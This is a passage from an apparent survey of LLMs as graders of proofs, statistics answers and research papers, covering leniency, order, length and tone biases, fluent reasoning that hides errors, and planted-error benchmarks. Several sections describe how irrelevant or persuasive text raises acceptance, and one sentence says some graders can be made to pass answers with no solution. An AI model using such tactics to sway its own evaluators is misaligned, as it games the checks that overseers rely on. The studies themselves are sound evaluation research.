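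Building each solution from a reference solution probably made the problem worse, because most of its text still resembled the reference that the grader received. The proofs in ProofBench, which models wrote from scratch, were much easier to mark. With a reference and marking scheme, Qwen3.5-9B had a QWK of 0.70 on ProofBench and 0.02 on the solutions with planted errors. Without them, it scored 0.47 and 0.06. Part of the difference may come from a wider spread of marks in ProofBench, but the model's root mean squared error with the reference and marking scheme was also smaller there, at 2.3 marks compared with 4.0 on the planted errors.

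A student who has memorised the structure of a standard derivation may write something similar to these doctored solutions. Instructors who give a grader a model answer should therefore test the grader on answers that follow the model answer closely but contain one serious mistake.

Training can reduce the leniency. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in 200 more solutions and trained Qwen3.5-9B on those solutions. The model's QWK on planted errors rose from 0.02 to 0.35, or to 0.23 when they left the 2025 USA olympiad out of the training data. Its QWK on ProofBench rose from 0.70 to 0.79.

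### Crediting steps that an early error has invalidated

The researchers write that larger models avoid this item-by-item marking, but one of their own cases shows Gemini 3 Pro doing it. The solution, again to the cupcake problem, matched people with single cupcakes. Gemini acknowledged the error and took marks off for the definition of the graph, but it judged the later work rigorous and gave full credit for two later items, applying Hall's theorem and reducing the problem to a smaller one. Its average mark over 16 attempts was 5.25, and the experts gave the solution 0.

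Gemini's approach would have been reasonable under some marking schemes, such as the one for the statistics exam, where a student kept the credit for interpreting a miscalculated Cohen's d because interpretation is a separate skill. In the cupcake proof, however, the theorem is irrelevant to the problem once the graph is wrong. A grader can tell which of these rules applies if the marking scheme states which items depend on others. The MathArena project's scheme for the 2026 USA olympiad includes such overall deductions.

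### Why marking the same proof many times helps little

If a grader's marks for a proof are too high by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation s, the expected squared error of the mean of n marks is

b² + s²/n

Repeating the marking shrinks only the second term. With b = 2 and s = 1, going from one mark to sixteen lowers the squared error from 5 to 4.06, and more repetitions cannot bring it below 4.

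Gemini 3 Pro's errors were mostly of the first kind. Its 16 attempts agreed on 38 of the 48 solutions, and taking the most common mark raised its QWK only from 0.449 to 0.454. Its bias stayed at about +1.4 marks. Ospanov and colleagues had set the models to give nearly the same output each time, which limits how much voting can help. But Mahdavi and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from averaging repeated marks in most versions of their workflow. Averaging marks across four different versions did help, lowering the error on the IMO shortlist to 1.11 marks.

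### A grader that argues for every possible mark

Ospanov and colleagues created variety in another way, with a method they call MABGrader. The name refers to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might be better. In MABGrader, each mark from 0 to 7 is a machine:

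1. For each of the eight marks, the model writes the strongest case it can for awarding that mark.
2. Under a different prompt, the same model rates how fair each case is from 1 to 5, and the program rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.
3. The program repeatedly chooses a case to have rated again, until there are 16 ratings in total.
4. It returns the mark with the best-rated case, or the lowest such mark if there is a tie.

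In the third stage, the program chooses the mark g with the highest value of

μ_g + c√(2 ln t / N_g)

Here μ_g is the average rating of the case for mark g, N_g is the number of ratings it has had, t is the number of the current round and c is 0.25. The second term is larger for cases with fewer ratings. Suppose the case for 0 always gets the top rating of 1, while the case for 1 got 0.75 in its only rating and the other cases did badly. In round 9 the value for 0 is 1.52 and the value for 1 is 1.27, so the program has the case for 0 rated again. By round 12 that case has had four ratings and its value has dropped to 1.28, while the value for 1 has risen to 1.31, so the case for 1 gets a second rating.

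The case for giving the cupcake solution a 6 depended on the assumption that the student had silently corrected the definition later on, which the text did not support. MABGrader chose the case for 0, which did not require that assumption.

| Model | QWK, one attempt | QWK, most common of 16 marks | QWK, MABGrader | Bias, most common of 16 marks | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
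| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

The three lenient models improved most. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already slightly harsh and hardly changed.

The bandit rule mainly saves computation. With Qwen3.5-27B, it reached a QWK of 0.57 using 16 ratings, while rating every case five times took 40 ratings and gave 0.56. Rating each case once gave 0.40. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing a case for every mark and rating the cases more than once.

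Some of it may also come from the rule for ties. In another solution, worth 5, Gemini treated an algebraic error as a typo and gave 7 in all 16 attempts. Under MABGrader, it rated the case for 5 and the case for 7 as equally fair, and the program returned 5 because it was the lower mark. The tie rule corrects for leniency without recognising the error, and it would make an already strict grader stricter. The method also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be applied to new research as it stands.

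### Graduate and research-level proofs

Experts find it harder to agree on marks for more advanced problems. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several evaluators marked answers to 43 research-level questions on a scale of 0 to 3. Two evaluators gave the same mark in 56.2% of comparisons and were within one mark in 89.6%. That is modest agreement for a scale with only four marks, and it limits how closely a model's marks can be expected to match an expert's.

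*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of three experts on graduate-level proofs in graph theory. Five models each wrote proofs for 11 problems, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to reason step by step. On the plain-prompt proofs, GPT-4o's kappa with each expert was between 0.48 and 0.51, while the average among the experts was 0.68. On the step-by-step proofs, GPT-4o's kappa with each expert was between 0.52 and 0.64, and the average among the experts was 0.61. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was thus moderate to substantial. It is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better.

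GPT-4o and the experts sometimes rejected the same proofs for different reasons. On a problem about even cycles in graphs with many edges, two experts found that models had invented or misstated a theorem, while GPT-4o classified the error as choosing the wrong method. On a problem about long paths, GPT-4o mostly classified the proofs as unfinished, while the experts found that they applied a suitable method incorrectly. A student would need different advice for each type of error. In most cases at least two of the three experts independently named the same type of error, so unclear categories are unlikely to explain all of these differences.

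The length of an answer may also have affected the verdicts. When told to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote an average of 7,611 words per proof. GPT-4o accepted none of these proofs and the experts accepted 18%, which is only about two proofs because there were 11 problems. The experts had trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers.

As in the legal study, agreement between model graders is not a reliable sign that their marks are correct. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a Nemotron system that entered the 2026 IMO and earned 30 of 42 marks from the official graders, one more than a gold medal required. During the contest, the system used a model to check its proofs, and a separate jury of models marked them afterwards. The two sets of scores agreed closely but shared an error, which the paper attributes to a blind spot common to model graders. After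 the deadline, the system found another proof for the sixth problem. Its checker did not accept the proof, but a human grader unofficially gave it 4 out of 7, more than the submitted proof had earned.

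## Controlled tests of why graders accept invalid steps

Comparing a model's marks with an expert's shows how often the model is wrong but rarely why. For example, DeepSeek may have given the gambler's-ruin solution 3.5 out of 5 because it overlooked the wrong number or because it rewarded the textbook vocabulary, and the mark alone doesn't show which.

Controlled tests can distinguish between such explanations by changing one thing at a time. The grader's verdict should change if researchers introduce an error into a step, but not if they only swap the order of two answers.

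A model's verdict on the same text can also change by chance. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by sending each original prompt twice. For example, if swapping two answers changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 4, they attribute the other 6 to the order of the answers.

Another design leaves the solution unchanged and compares the grader's verdict with that of a formal checker, a program that checks logic mechanically. This design works only for arguments that someone can translate into formal logic, but for those arguments the correct verdict is objective.

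### Errors in symbols and errors in wording

In *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems in which people had judged every step correct. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step near the middle so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. In one case, "5! = 120" became "4! = 24", which is true but not what the solution needed.

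Three judges did two tasks. In one, they received the altered step and the steps before it, and judged whether the altered step followed. In the other, they received the whole solution and had to identify the first step that did not follow. The researchers repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| Judge | Altered steps caught | Sound steps flagged | Altered step located in whole solution | Sound solutions flagged |
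|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 56% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 68% | 40% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps partly because it objected so often, and o4-mini was better at telling valid steps from invalid ones. When given whole solutions, the judges found fault with 88% to 94% of the altered versions but also with 40% to 55% of the originals, so many of their objections probably had nothing to do with the altered step. When they named the wrong step, they tended to pick one that came too early, perhaps because they stopped at the first line that looked suspicious.

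Some of the false alarms may have arisen because the people who labelled the originals and the judges applied different standards. The labellers decided whether each step was correct and useful, while the judges had to decide whether it followed from what was already written. A correct step that skips some algebra could meet the labellers' standard but fail the judges'.

Mittal and Arike then looked at which altered steps o4-mini had missed. The steps it caught contained far more mathematical symbols than the ones it missed. It caught 95% of the edits that changed an operator, 93% of those that changed only numbers, and 81% of those that reworded much of the step but kept to the topic. The last figure comes from only 37 steps, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 91%. The few edits that all three judges missed were also mostly in ordinary language.

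A judge can compare a changed symbol directly with an earlier line, but it has to interpret a changed phrase first. The explanations from o4-mini fit this account. It usually cited a contradiction with earlier work when it rejected a step, but when it wrongly accepted one, it tended to call it "a valid next step" without elaborating.

The three judges often missed different invalid steps, so Mittal and Arike suggest combining them, which could raise detection above 98%. Rejecting every step that any judge flags would again raise false alarms, to at least 30% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

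Graders spot blatant nonsense more easily. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which are mostly language models retrained to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The models compared two correct answers to the same question. The researchers then replaced the reasoning in the better answer with an absurd version but kept the final result. One rewritten solution calculated the price of a magazine by dividing by a number of unicorn horns. The probability the models gave the rewritten answer typically fell by 0.83. Graders evidently consider more than the final answer, at least when they can compare the broken answer with a sound one.

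### Solutions with steps missing

Mittal and Arike also removed steps instead of altering them. Judges rated from 0 to 4 how much of the necessary reasoning was present, where 3 means most of it and 2 means several important steps are missing. GPT-4.1 gave the reference scores on the same scale, but it could also see the complete solution and a list of the removed steps.

| Middle steps removed | Reference score | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
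|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

In the last row, a 13-step solution would be missing 6 steps. The judges still rated roughly "most" of the reasoning as present.

No person checked the reference scores, so they may be too low. But the table also lets us compare GPT-4.1's scores with and without access to the missing steps. With half of the middle steps removed, it gave 2.44 when it could see them and 3.39 when it could not. This suggests that a complete reference solution would help a grader notice omissions, although the list of removed steps may also have prompted GPT-4.1 to give lower scores.

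The judges' scores barely tracked which solutions were more complete. Among solutions missing the same share of steps, the correlation with the reference scores was never above 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was close to zero when few steps were missing. Mittal and Arike suggest a finer scale and separate checks of each step, but tested neither.

### How a grader fills a gap

A grader may overlook a missing step because it supplies the step itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, show this with logic problems written in ordinary language. One problem includes this rule:

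Rule 5: if Operational and Dispensers are both true, then Controlled is true.

The problem states Dispensers as a fact, and a solution by the model QwQ-32B established Operational in its first step. In its second step, the solution cited these two statements and concluded Controlled, but it never mentioned Rule 5.

One can test such a step by looking for a case where everything cited is true and the conclusion is false. Here, one such case is that Operational and Dispensers are true and Controlled is false. Nothing the solution cited rules this out, so the conclusion does not follow. Rule 5 does rule it out, and another model's solution that cited the rule was valid.

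The formal checker, Prover9, rejected the step when it omitted Rule 5, but the LLM judges accepted it. They may have taken the rule from the problem or accepted the conclusion because it sounded reasonable, but either way they did not judge the argument as the solution stated it.

Many teachers would forgive this omission, since the rule was available and true. The habit is more dangerous when the missing premise is false. Suppose a student writes that children who used the workbook scored higher (p = 0.01), and that the workbook therefore improves reading. The argument needs a further premise, such as that the workbook was assigned at random. If parents chose it for their children, that premise is false, and a grader that silently assumes it will pass an unsupported conclusion.

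The judges also rejected some valid steps. In another solution, the problem's premise was that at least one of two statements was true. The solution had shown that each statement led to the same conclusion, and it then drew that conclusion in a single line. This step is valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected it when acting as the judge. When the same model only translated the step into formal logic, Prover9 gave the correct verdict.

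Wu and colleagues compared these arrangements with human verdicts.

| Method | Agreement on steps | Agreement on whole proofs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning first | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, Prover9 as judge | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The combination with Prover9 has a more impressive lead because only the judges had reference proofs. But the problems were built from formal logic, so they were unusually easy to translate back into it. The translating model could also fill a gap by adding a premise that the solution left out. Barkallah and colleagues had a similar problem when rewriting proofs as separate blocks.

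### When fluent reasoning makes a wrong answer look right

If graders respond to how an argument sounds, showing them more of it could make their grading less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* tests this by having judges mark the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges had to give their verdicts without reasoning first.

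One set contained 140 answers by Qwen3-8B to competition mathematics problems, half of them correct. These counts follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted (of 70), answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected (of 70), answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37 | 59 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24 | 61 | 4 | 0 |
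| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 49 | 14 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 58 | 61 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49 | 38 | 2 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

The two Qwen judges accepted nearly everything once they saw the reasoning, even though it contained the error that led to each wrong answer and so should have made the errors easier to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught more wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, which the study calls a strong judge, accepted most of the wrong answers with or without the reasoning.

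More convincing reasoning also led the strong judges to accept more wrong answers. On factual questions answered by DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o accepted about 17% of the wrong answers when it saw only the answer and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure rose from 12% to 63%. A long explanation can contain a wrong premise near the start and still be consistent from one sentence to the next.

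To test whether fluency itself mattered, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, and left the answers unchanged. Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61% when the sentences came at the start of the reasoning, but only to 86% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 49% to 18% and 39%, respectively.

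This is good evidence that the flow of the text affects the verdict, since a remark about the Earth's orbit has no bearing on whether an answer is right. The interruptions did not necessarily make the judges more accurate, because they could have lowered pass rates partly by causing the judges to reject more correct answers. False versions of the sentences usually lowered pass rates further, but adding more false sentences had no consistent effect.

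Hiding the reasoning avoids the problem if the grader only has to check the final answer, but it doesn't help a teacher who wants the reasoning graded.

### Style and the stronger model's mistakes

Earlier research had suggested that style influences judges. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. Without checking the mathematics, simple statistical programs correctly predicted 70% to 75% of the verdicts from the solutions' choice of words or from patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

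The experiment shows that style and verdicts are correlated, but that figure doesn't show how much style influences the verdicts. Correct solutions may be written differently from incorrect ones, so the verdicts of a judge that examined only the mathematics could still correlate with style. If a judge says "both correct" most of the time, a program can also score well by always predicting that verdict. The test with irrelevant sentences is better evidence of cause.

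Stephan and colleagues also found that judges favoured the stronger of two models even when its answer was wrong. The judges' accuracy was often below 20% when only the weaker model was right, but sometimes approached 100% when only the stronger model was right. The researchers suspect that stronger models write more persuasively.

Shared mistakes could produce the same pattern. Problems that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right are unusual, and many will contain something that misleads strong models. The judges analysed here were among the stronger models, so it may have misled them too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to rewrite one model's solutions in the other's style and have the judges assess them again.

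As a remedy, the researchers had the judge solve the problem itself and took the most common of the three answers. On average, this was at least as accurate as letting the judge choose between the two solutions. The method works only for questions with a definite final answer.

More recent judges still react to tone. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that a model had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had one of these tones, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the bias also affected the 2026 language models in the study. Both original answers reached the right result and differed mainly in clarity, so an angry rewrite may have made the better one less clear. No one has measured how much of the effect is due to tone alone.

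The judges also penalised answers for invented citations. When researchers added one to the better answer, the typical decision model's accuracy fell from 66% to 41%. Older judges, by contrast, were known for trusting citations too much. Distrusting a fake citation is reasonable, but the experiment included no real ones, so it cannot show whether judges would also penalise students for citing real sources.

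With the right wording, people can even get some graders to pass answers that contain no solution at all.

### Answer order and length

The order of answers matters only when a grader compares them. Order bias used to be among the best-known weaknesses of LLM judges, but it is small in the best recent models. For the five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond what would be expected by chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024.

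Cheaper models are more biased by the order of the answers they compare. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the share of wins for the answer in one position differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.125 for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Among 908 pairs on which its verdicts were inconsistent, it chose whichever summary came second 794 times and whichever came first once. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias is worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and nearly disappears when models reason at length before answering.

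All eight decision models were biased by the order of the answers, even though they were told to ignore it. Asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes this bias by design, since each answer appears once in each position. This doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

The effect of length has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded answers padded with redundant phrases, but all five of the 2026 language models penalised the better answer when it was padded. Tests that pad only the worse answer would miss this, because penalising padding makes a judge look more accurate on those tests.

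### Preference for a model's own answers

In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers. A model may do this because it recognises and favours its own writing, or because it repeats the mistake that produced the answer.

The study of long reasoning chains partly tests whether authorship affects a model's judgments. Qwen3-8B answered factual questions and then immediately judged its own answers, accepting 61.4% of them. Acting as a separate judge that could see the reasoning, it accepted 61.7%. Qwen3-14B, which had not written the answers, accepted 62.6% of them. Authorship made almost no difference, and the visible reasoning seems to have mattered more. But these judges all belong to one model family and may share errors and stylistic preferences.

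Giving the grader a reference answer has some support as a remedy. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) gave older models the correct answers to factual questions and found no significant sign that they favoured their own output. Some models also correctly judged answers to questions they had first answered wrongly.

### When the reference answer is wrong or too short

That remedy depends on having a correct reference. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that judges without one agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves, and that references written by experts largely solved the problem.

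Judges do not always follow a wrong reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with different ones and told judges to grade by them, but the judges often relied on their own knowledge instead.

The paper treats this as a failure because the judges' task was to apply the reference they were given. In a classroom, overriding the reference could sometimes protect students from a mistake in the answer key. But a judge that overrides a wrong reference when it is confident may also override a correct one, which is more serious in subjects where common knowledge is unreliable. For example, a model that has learned the popular misreading of p-values may apply it even when the prompt includes a correct solution.

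A correct reference can also be too short. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used an LLM judge to mark answers to Korean legal questions. The judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time, and in most disagreements it failed an answer that people accepted. This happened mainly when the reference was brief and the answer gave more detail, which the judge treated as a departure from the reference. It also passed some vague answers that left out essential names, such as that of the responsible ministry. The paper identifies these causes from selected examples and does not test a longer reference.

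### Letting the judge reason before it answers

Most of the experiments with long reasoning chains and with decision models made the judge give a verdict without reasoning first. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* measures how a small model, Qwen3 4B, judges differently when it can reason first. The model chose the better of two answers in four kinds of task: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The table averages the published results to compare reasoning first with other ways of helping the judge.

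| Method | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Computation compared with an immediate verdict | Accuracy on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | – | 1.0 | 77.1% |
| Several verdicts combined | 0.9 | 3.0 | 77.8% |
| Seven marked examples | 4.5 | 8.2 | 79.2% |
| Rubric | 4.9 | 1.3 | 78.5% |
| Reference answer from another model | 6.2 | 1.4 | 85.7% |
| Reasoning first | 10.5 | 1.8 | 96.1% |

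Reasoning before giving a verdict also made verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. It raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the two answers were swapped from 83.4% to 91.3%. The share that stayed the same after another model lengthened the worse answer rose from 73.9% to 83.5%, so about one verdict in six still changed.

Reasoning first did not make up for a model being too weak. Qwen3 0.6B still got fewer than half of the difficult chat comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. Reasoning also does not guarantee that a judge will look for gaps. The o4-mini model was trained to reason before answering, but it still missed 8% of the altered steps and gave far too much credit to solutions with steps removed.

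Safety was the exception in these results. A rubric raised accuracy on safety tasks from 84.2% to 95.3%, while having the judge reason before giving its verdict raised it only to 87.7%. The researchers attribute this to safety tasks requiring a judge to apply a particular policy, which it cannot work out by thinking harder.

### Which of these failures matter most for statistics

None of these experiments used statistical answers, so their relevance to statistics is an inference. The experiments on plausible wording and missing premises seem the most worrying.

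Suppose a test gives a p-value of 0.40. It would be fair to conclude that "the data do not show that the workbook helps." Changing this to "the data show that the workbook does not help" makes the conclusion invalid, because a small study could easily miss a real benefit. If other graders resemble o4-mini, they are more likely to miss this kind of error, which changes no number or symbol, than a wrong number in the test statistic.

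When a solution doesn't mention the assumptions behind a statistical test, such as a t-test, a capable model can fill them in. In a data analysis, unlike in most logic problems, those assumptions may be false. Incomplete mathematics solutions received inflated scores, which suggests that asking a model for a general impression of completeness will not reveal the omission.

An overstated conclusion also comes at the end of the answer, usually after several lines of correct work, so there is no later line for it to contradict. Irrelevant sentences disturbed judges less at the end of the reasoning than at the start. If the same is true of real errors, the workbook student's false remark about a 3% chance is where a grader is least likely to react to it.

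Answer order matters less, since teachers usually mark one answer at a time. A brief reference solution could do more harm. If it gives only the test, the p-value and the decision, a grader might penalise a student for also checking the conditions and explaining the limits of the result, just as the judge of legal answers penalised extra detail.

Reasoning before giving a grade should help a model catch errors it can work out for itself, such as confusing P(result | null hypothesis) with P(null hypothesis | result). Other marking decisions depend partly on convention, such as whether a student must state that the groups were randomly assigned, or loses a mark for writing "proves" instead of "suggests". Statistics marking resembles the safety tasks in this respect, so a rubric that names the required conditions and the forbidden conclusions may help more than it did in the general reasoning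 tests.

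## Finding statistical errors in research papers

A reviewer who checks a research paper has no reference solution and no rubric of likely mistakes, and the argument is spread over text, tables and figures. Suppose the workbook study became a paper. In the abstract, the researchers report that the workbook improved reading scores (p = 0.03). In the methods section, they mention that the children took twenty different tests, and a table in the appendix shows that only the reading test gave a p-value below 0.05. Each passage could be accurate, and a reviewer would notice the problem only by putting them together.

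False alarms are also more costly than in an exam, because most statements in a published paper are sound. Let w be the share of statements that are wrong, r the share of wrong statements that a checker flags (its recall) and f the share of sound statements that it flags by mistake. The share of its flags that are right (its precision) is

Precision = rw / (rw + f(1 − w))

If a checker flagged 60% of wrong statements and 2% of sound ones, 96% of its flags would be right on the proofs in Hard2Verify, where 42% of the steps were wrong. In a paper with 4 wrong statements among 400, it would find an average of 2.4 errors and raise 7.9 false alarms, so only 23% of its flags would be right. Someone who knows the subject would have to investigate every flag.

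### Errors planted in machine-learning papers

Planting errors in papers lets researchers measure recall, because they know which errors there are to find. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) did this with papers accepted to the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed each paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages so that the paper no longer supported one of those claims. The rewritten passages had to read smoothly and resemble a mistake that the paper's own authors could have made. The final set has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

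One of these papers is about reviewers who collude by bidding to review one another's work. A program assigns papers to reviewers by a matching score, and in the original paper a bid doubles that score. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1. For a typical text similarity of 0.52, a bid originally raised the score from 0.26 to 0.52, but with the new formula it raises the score only to 0.36. The reported result, that colluders can get up to 30% of the papers they want, is no longer believable. No other sentence directly contradicts the new formula, so a checker has to work out how it would affect the scores to find the error. A wrong formula for a standard error would be hard to spot for the same reason.

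Five models searched the altered papers, and each could return up to ten passages, starting with the most serious suspected error. Xi and colleagues counted the planted error as found if any returned passage matched a passage the error affected. Two passages matched if they shared enough words in the same order, or if an LLM judge decided they were the same excerpt.

| Model | Found by first passage | Found by first three | Found by all passages | Average number of passages |
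|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 did best, partly because it returned more passages. For every model, a person would have to read about 19 to 25 passages for each planted error found. Not all the other passages are false alarms, since several passages can point to the same error and a published paper can contain errors that nobody planted. Xi and colleagues did not check the other passages, so their test measures recall but not precision.

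The scoring was generous in one respect, because a model only had to locate the error, not explain it. In the collusion paper, the error affected the passages reporting the 30% result, among others, so a model that objected to that result for an unrelated reason would still have received credit.

The choice of errors, by contrast, probably lowered the scores. Before the main test, Xi and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini each search for the errors it had planted, and discarded every error the model located. GPT-5 located 726 of 1,358 (53%) and Gemini just under half. The models had some help in this search, because they were told in the prompt that someone had tried to invalidate one of the paper's claims. But FLAWS contains only errors that a strong model had already missed once, so 39% probably understates how often GPT-5 would find planted errors not selected for difficulty.

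The automatic scoring seems sound. It matched human annotators on 246 of 253 verdicts, although this comparison leaves out 32 cases where the annotators disagreed.

About half of the 713 planted errors concern a paper's assumptions, and a quarter concern its algorithms or proofs. The category closest to statistics, incorrect or incomplete analysis, contains 97 errors. No category is limited to statistical mistakes such as a misused test.

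### Planted p-values and overstated claims

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted statistical errors in research papers. The audit covers 165 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), 55 of which received a total of 145 errors. Each error contradicted something left in the paper, such as a table or figure, so a careful reader could detect it. Two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then wrote ordinary reviews. An LLM judge counted an error as detected only if the review identified both its location and what was wrong, a stricter rule than the one in FLAWS.

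The two models detected 12.1% of the errors overall, but the rate varied greatly by type. In this table, the first number in each pair is for reviews of the text alone, and the second is for reviews of the text with its figures.

| Type of error | Example | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid p-value | A "significant" improvement with p = 0.08 | 67%, 71% | 28%, 17% |
| Contradictory number | A speed-up of 2.25 times becomes 2.5 times in the abstract | 36%, 20% | 1%, 3% |
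| Reversed trend | Accuracy that improves with depth now gets worse | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The high rate for p-values is less encouraging than it looks. In Alharbi's example, the word "significantly" and the value 0.08 are in the same sentence, so a model can detect the error from that sentence alone by applying the usual threshold of 0.05. The workbook student's mistake would probably be harder to detect, because 0.03 is below 0.05 and only the interpretation is wrong.

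Overstated claims more closely resemble errors of interpretation. Alharbi's example changes "performs comparably to prior methods" to "consistently surpasses all prior methods", and a reviewer has to compare the new wording with the results to see that it goes too far. Pixtral-Large detected contradictory numbers second most often, which implies that it caught at most 36% of the overstated claims when it had only the text, and at most 20% when it also had the figures.

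Giving the models the figures made them score papers more generously and detect a smaller share of the errors. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway, much as graders fill in steps that the writer left out of an argument.

The models' scores hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. When given only the text, both models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers. Alharbi does not compare a paper's scores with and without its planted errors, so it is unclear whether the errors lowered them. A model that scores rejected and accepted papers almost equally would probably not deduct much for one invalid p-value.

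Instructing the models to cross-check the paper, by comparing numbers in the abstract with those in the tables, and descriptions of figures with the images, raised detection of planted errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. Many of the planted errors were of these kinds, so the same instruction may help less with other kinds. An instruction for statistical review would have to name different checks, such as comparing the number of outcomes in the methods section with the number in the results.

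### Errors already in published papers

A planted error may be easier or harder to notice than a mistake a scientist makes by accident. Researchers can avoid this problem by using papers with documented errors, for example in a withdrawal notice. But Xi and colleagues point out that these notices often do not specify the error, and that a withdrawn paper may contain other errors. They describe an earlier collection that people annotated by hand, which has clear labels but only 91 errors from 83 papers.

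A model can instead search ordinary papers, with people checking the errors it reports. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Err Is Human* with 2,500 papers from two large machine-learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and a journal, TMLR. GPT-5 first listed each paper's objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between the text and the tables. A second call to GPT-5 reviewed the list, removed false alarms and marked the mistakes that could change a result or its interpretation.

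The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of the reported mistakes, 54.0% were in mathematics or formulas, 31.4% in the text, 9.3% in tables or figures and 5.3% in cross-references. It marked at least one mistake as potentially serious in about 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers.

To estimate precision, the researchers examined all 316 complaints about 60 papers and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially serious, so most were minor. The researchers had also developed the checker and could read its reasoning before deciding, so independent experts might have confirmed fewer complaints.

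Reviewing the problems the checker flagged doesn't show how many mistakes it missed, so Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, including 66.7% of the mistakes in mathematics and 55.9% of those in the text. That gap could be due to chance, since each category had few mistakes, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that graders miss changes in wording more often than changes in symbols.

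Combining the two tests gives a rough estimate of how many mistakes a paper really contains. The precision removes the false alarms from the count and the recall adds the mistakes that the checker missed:

Mistakes per paper ≈ 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

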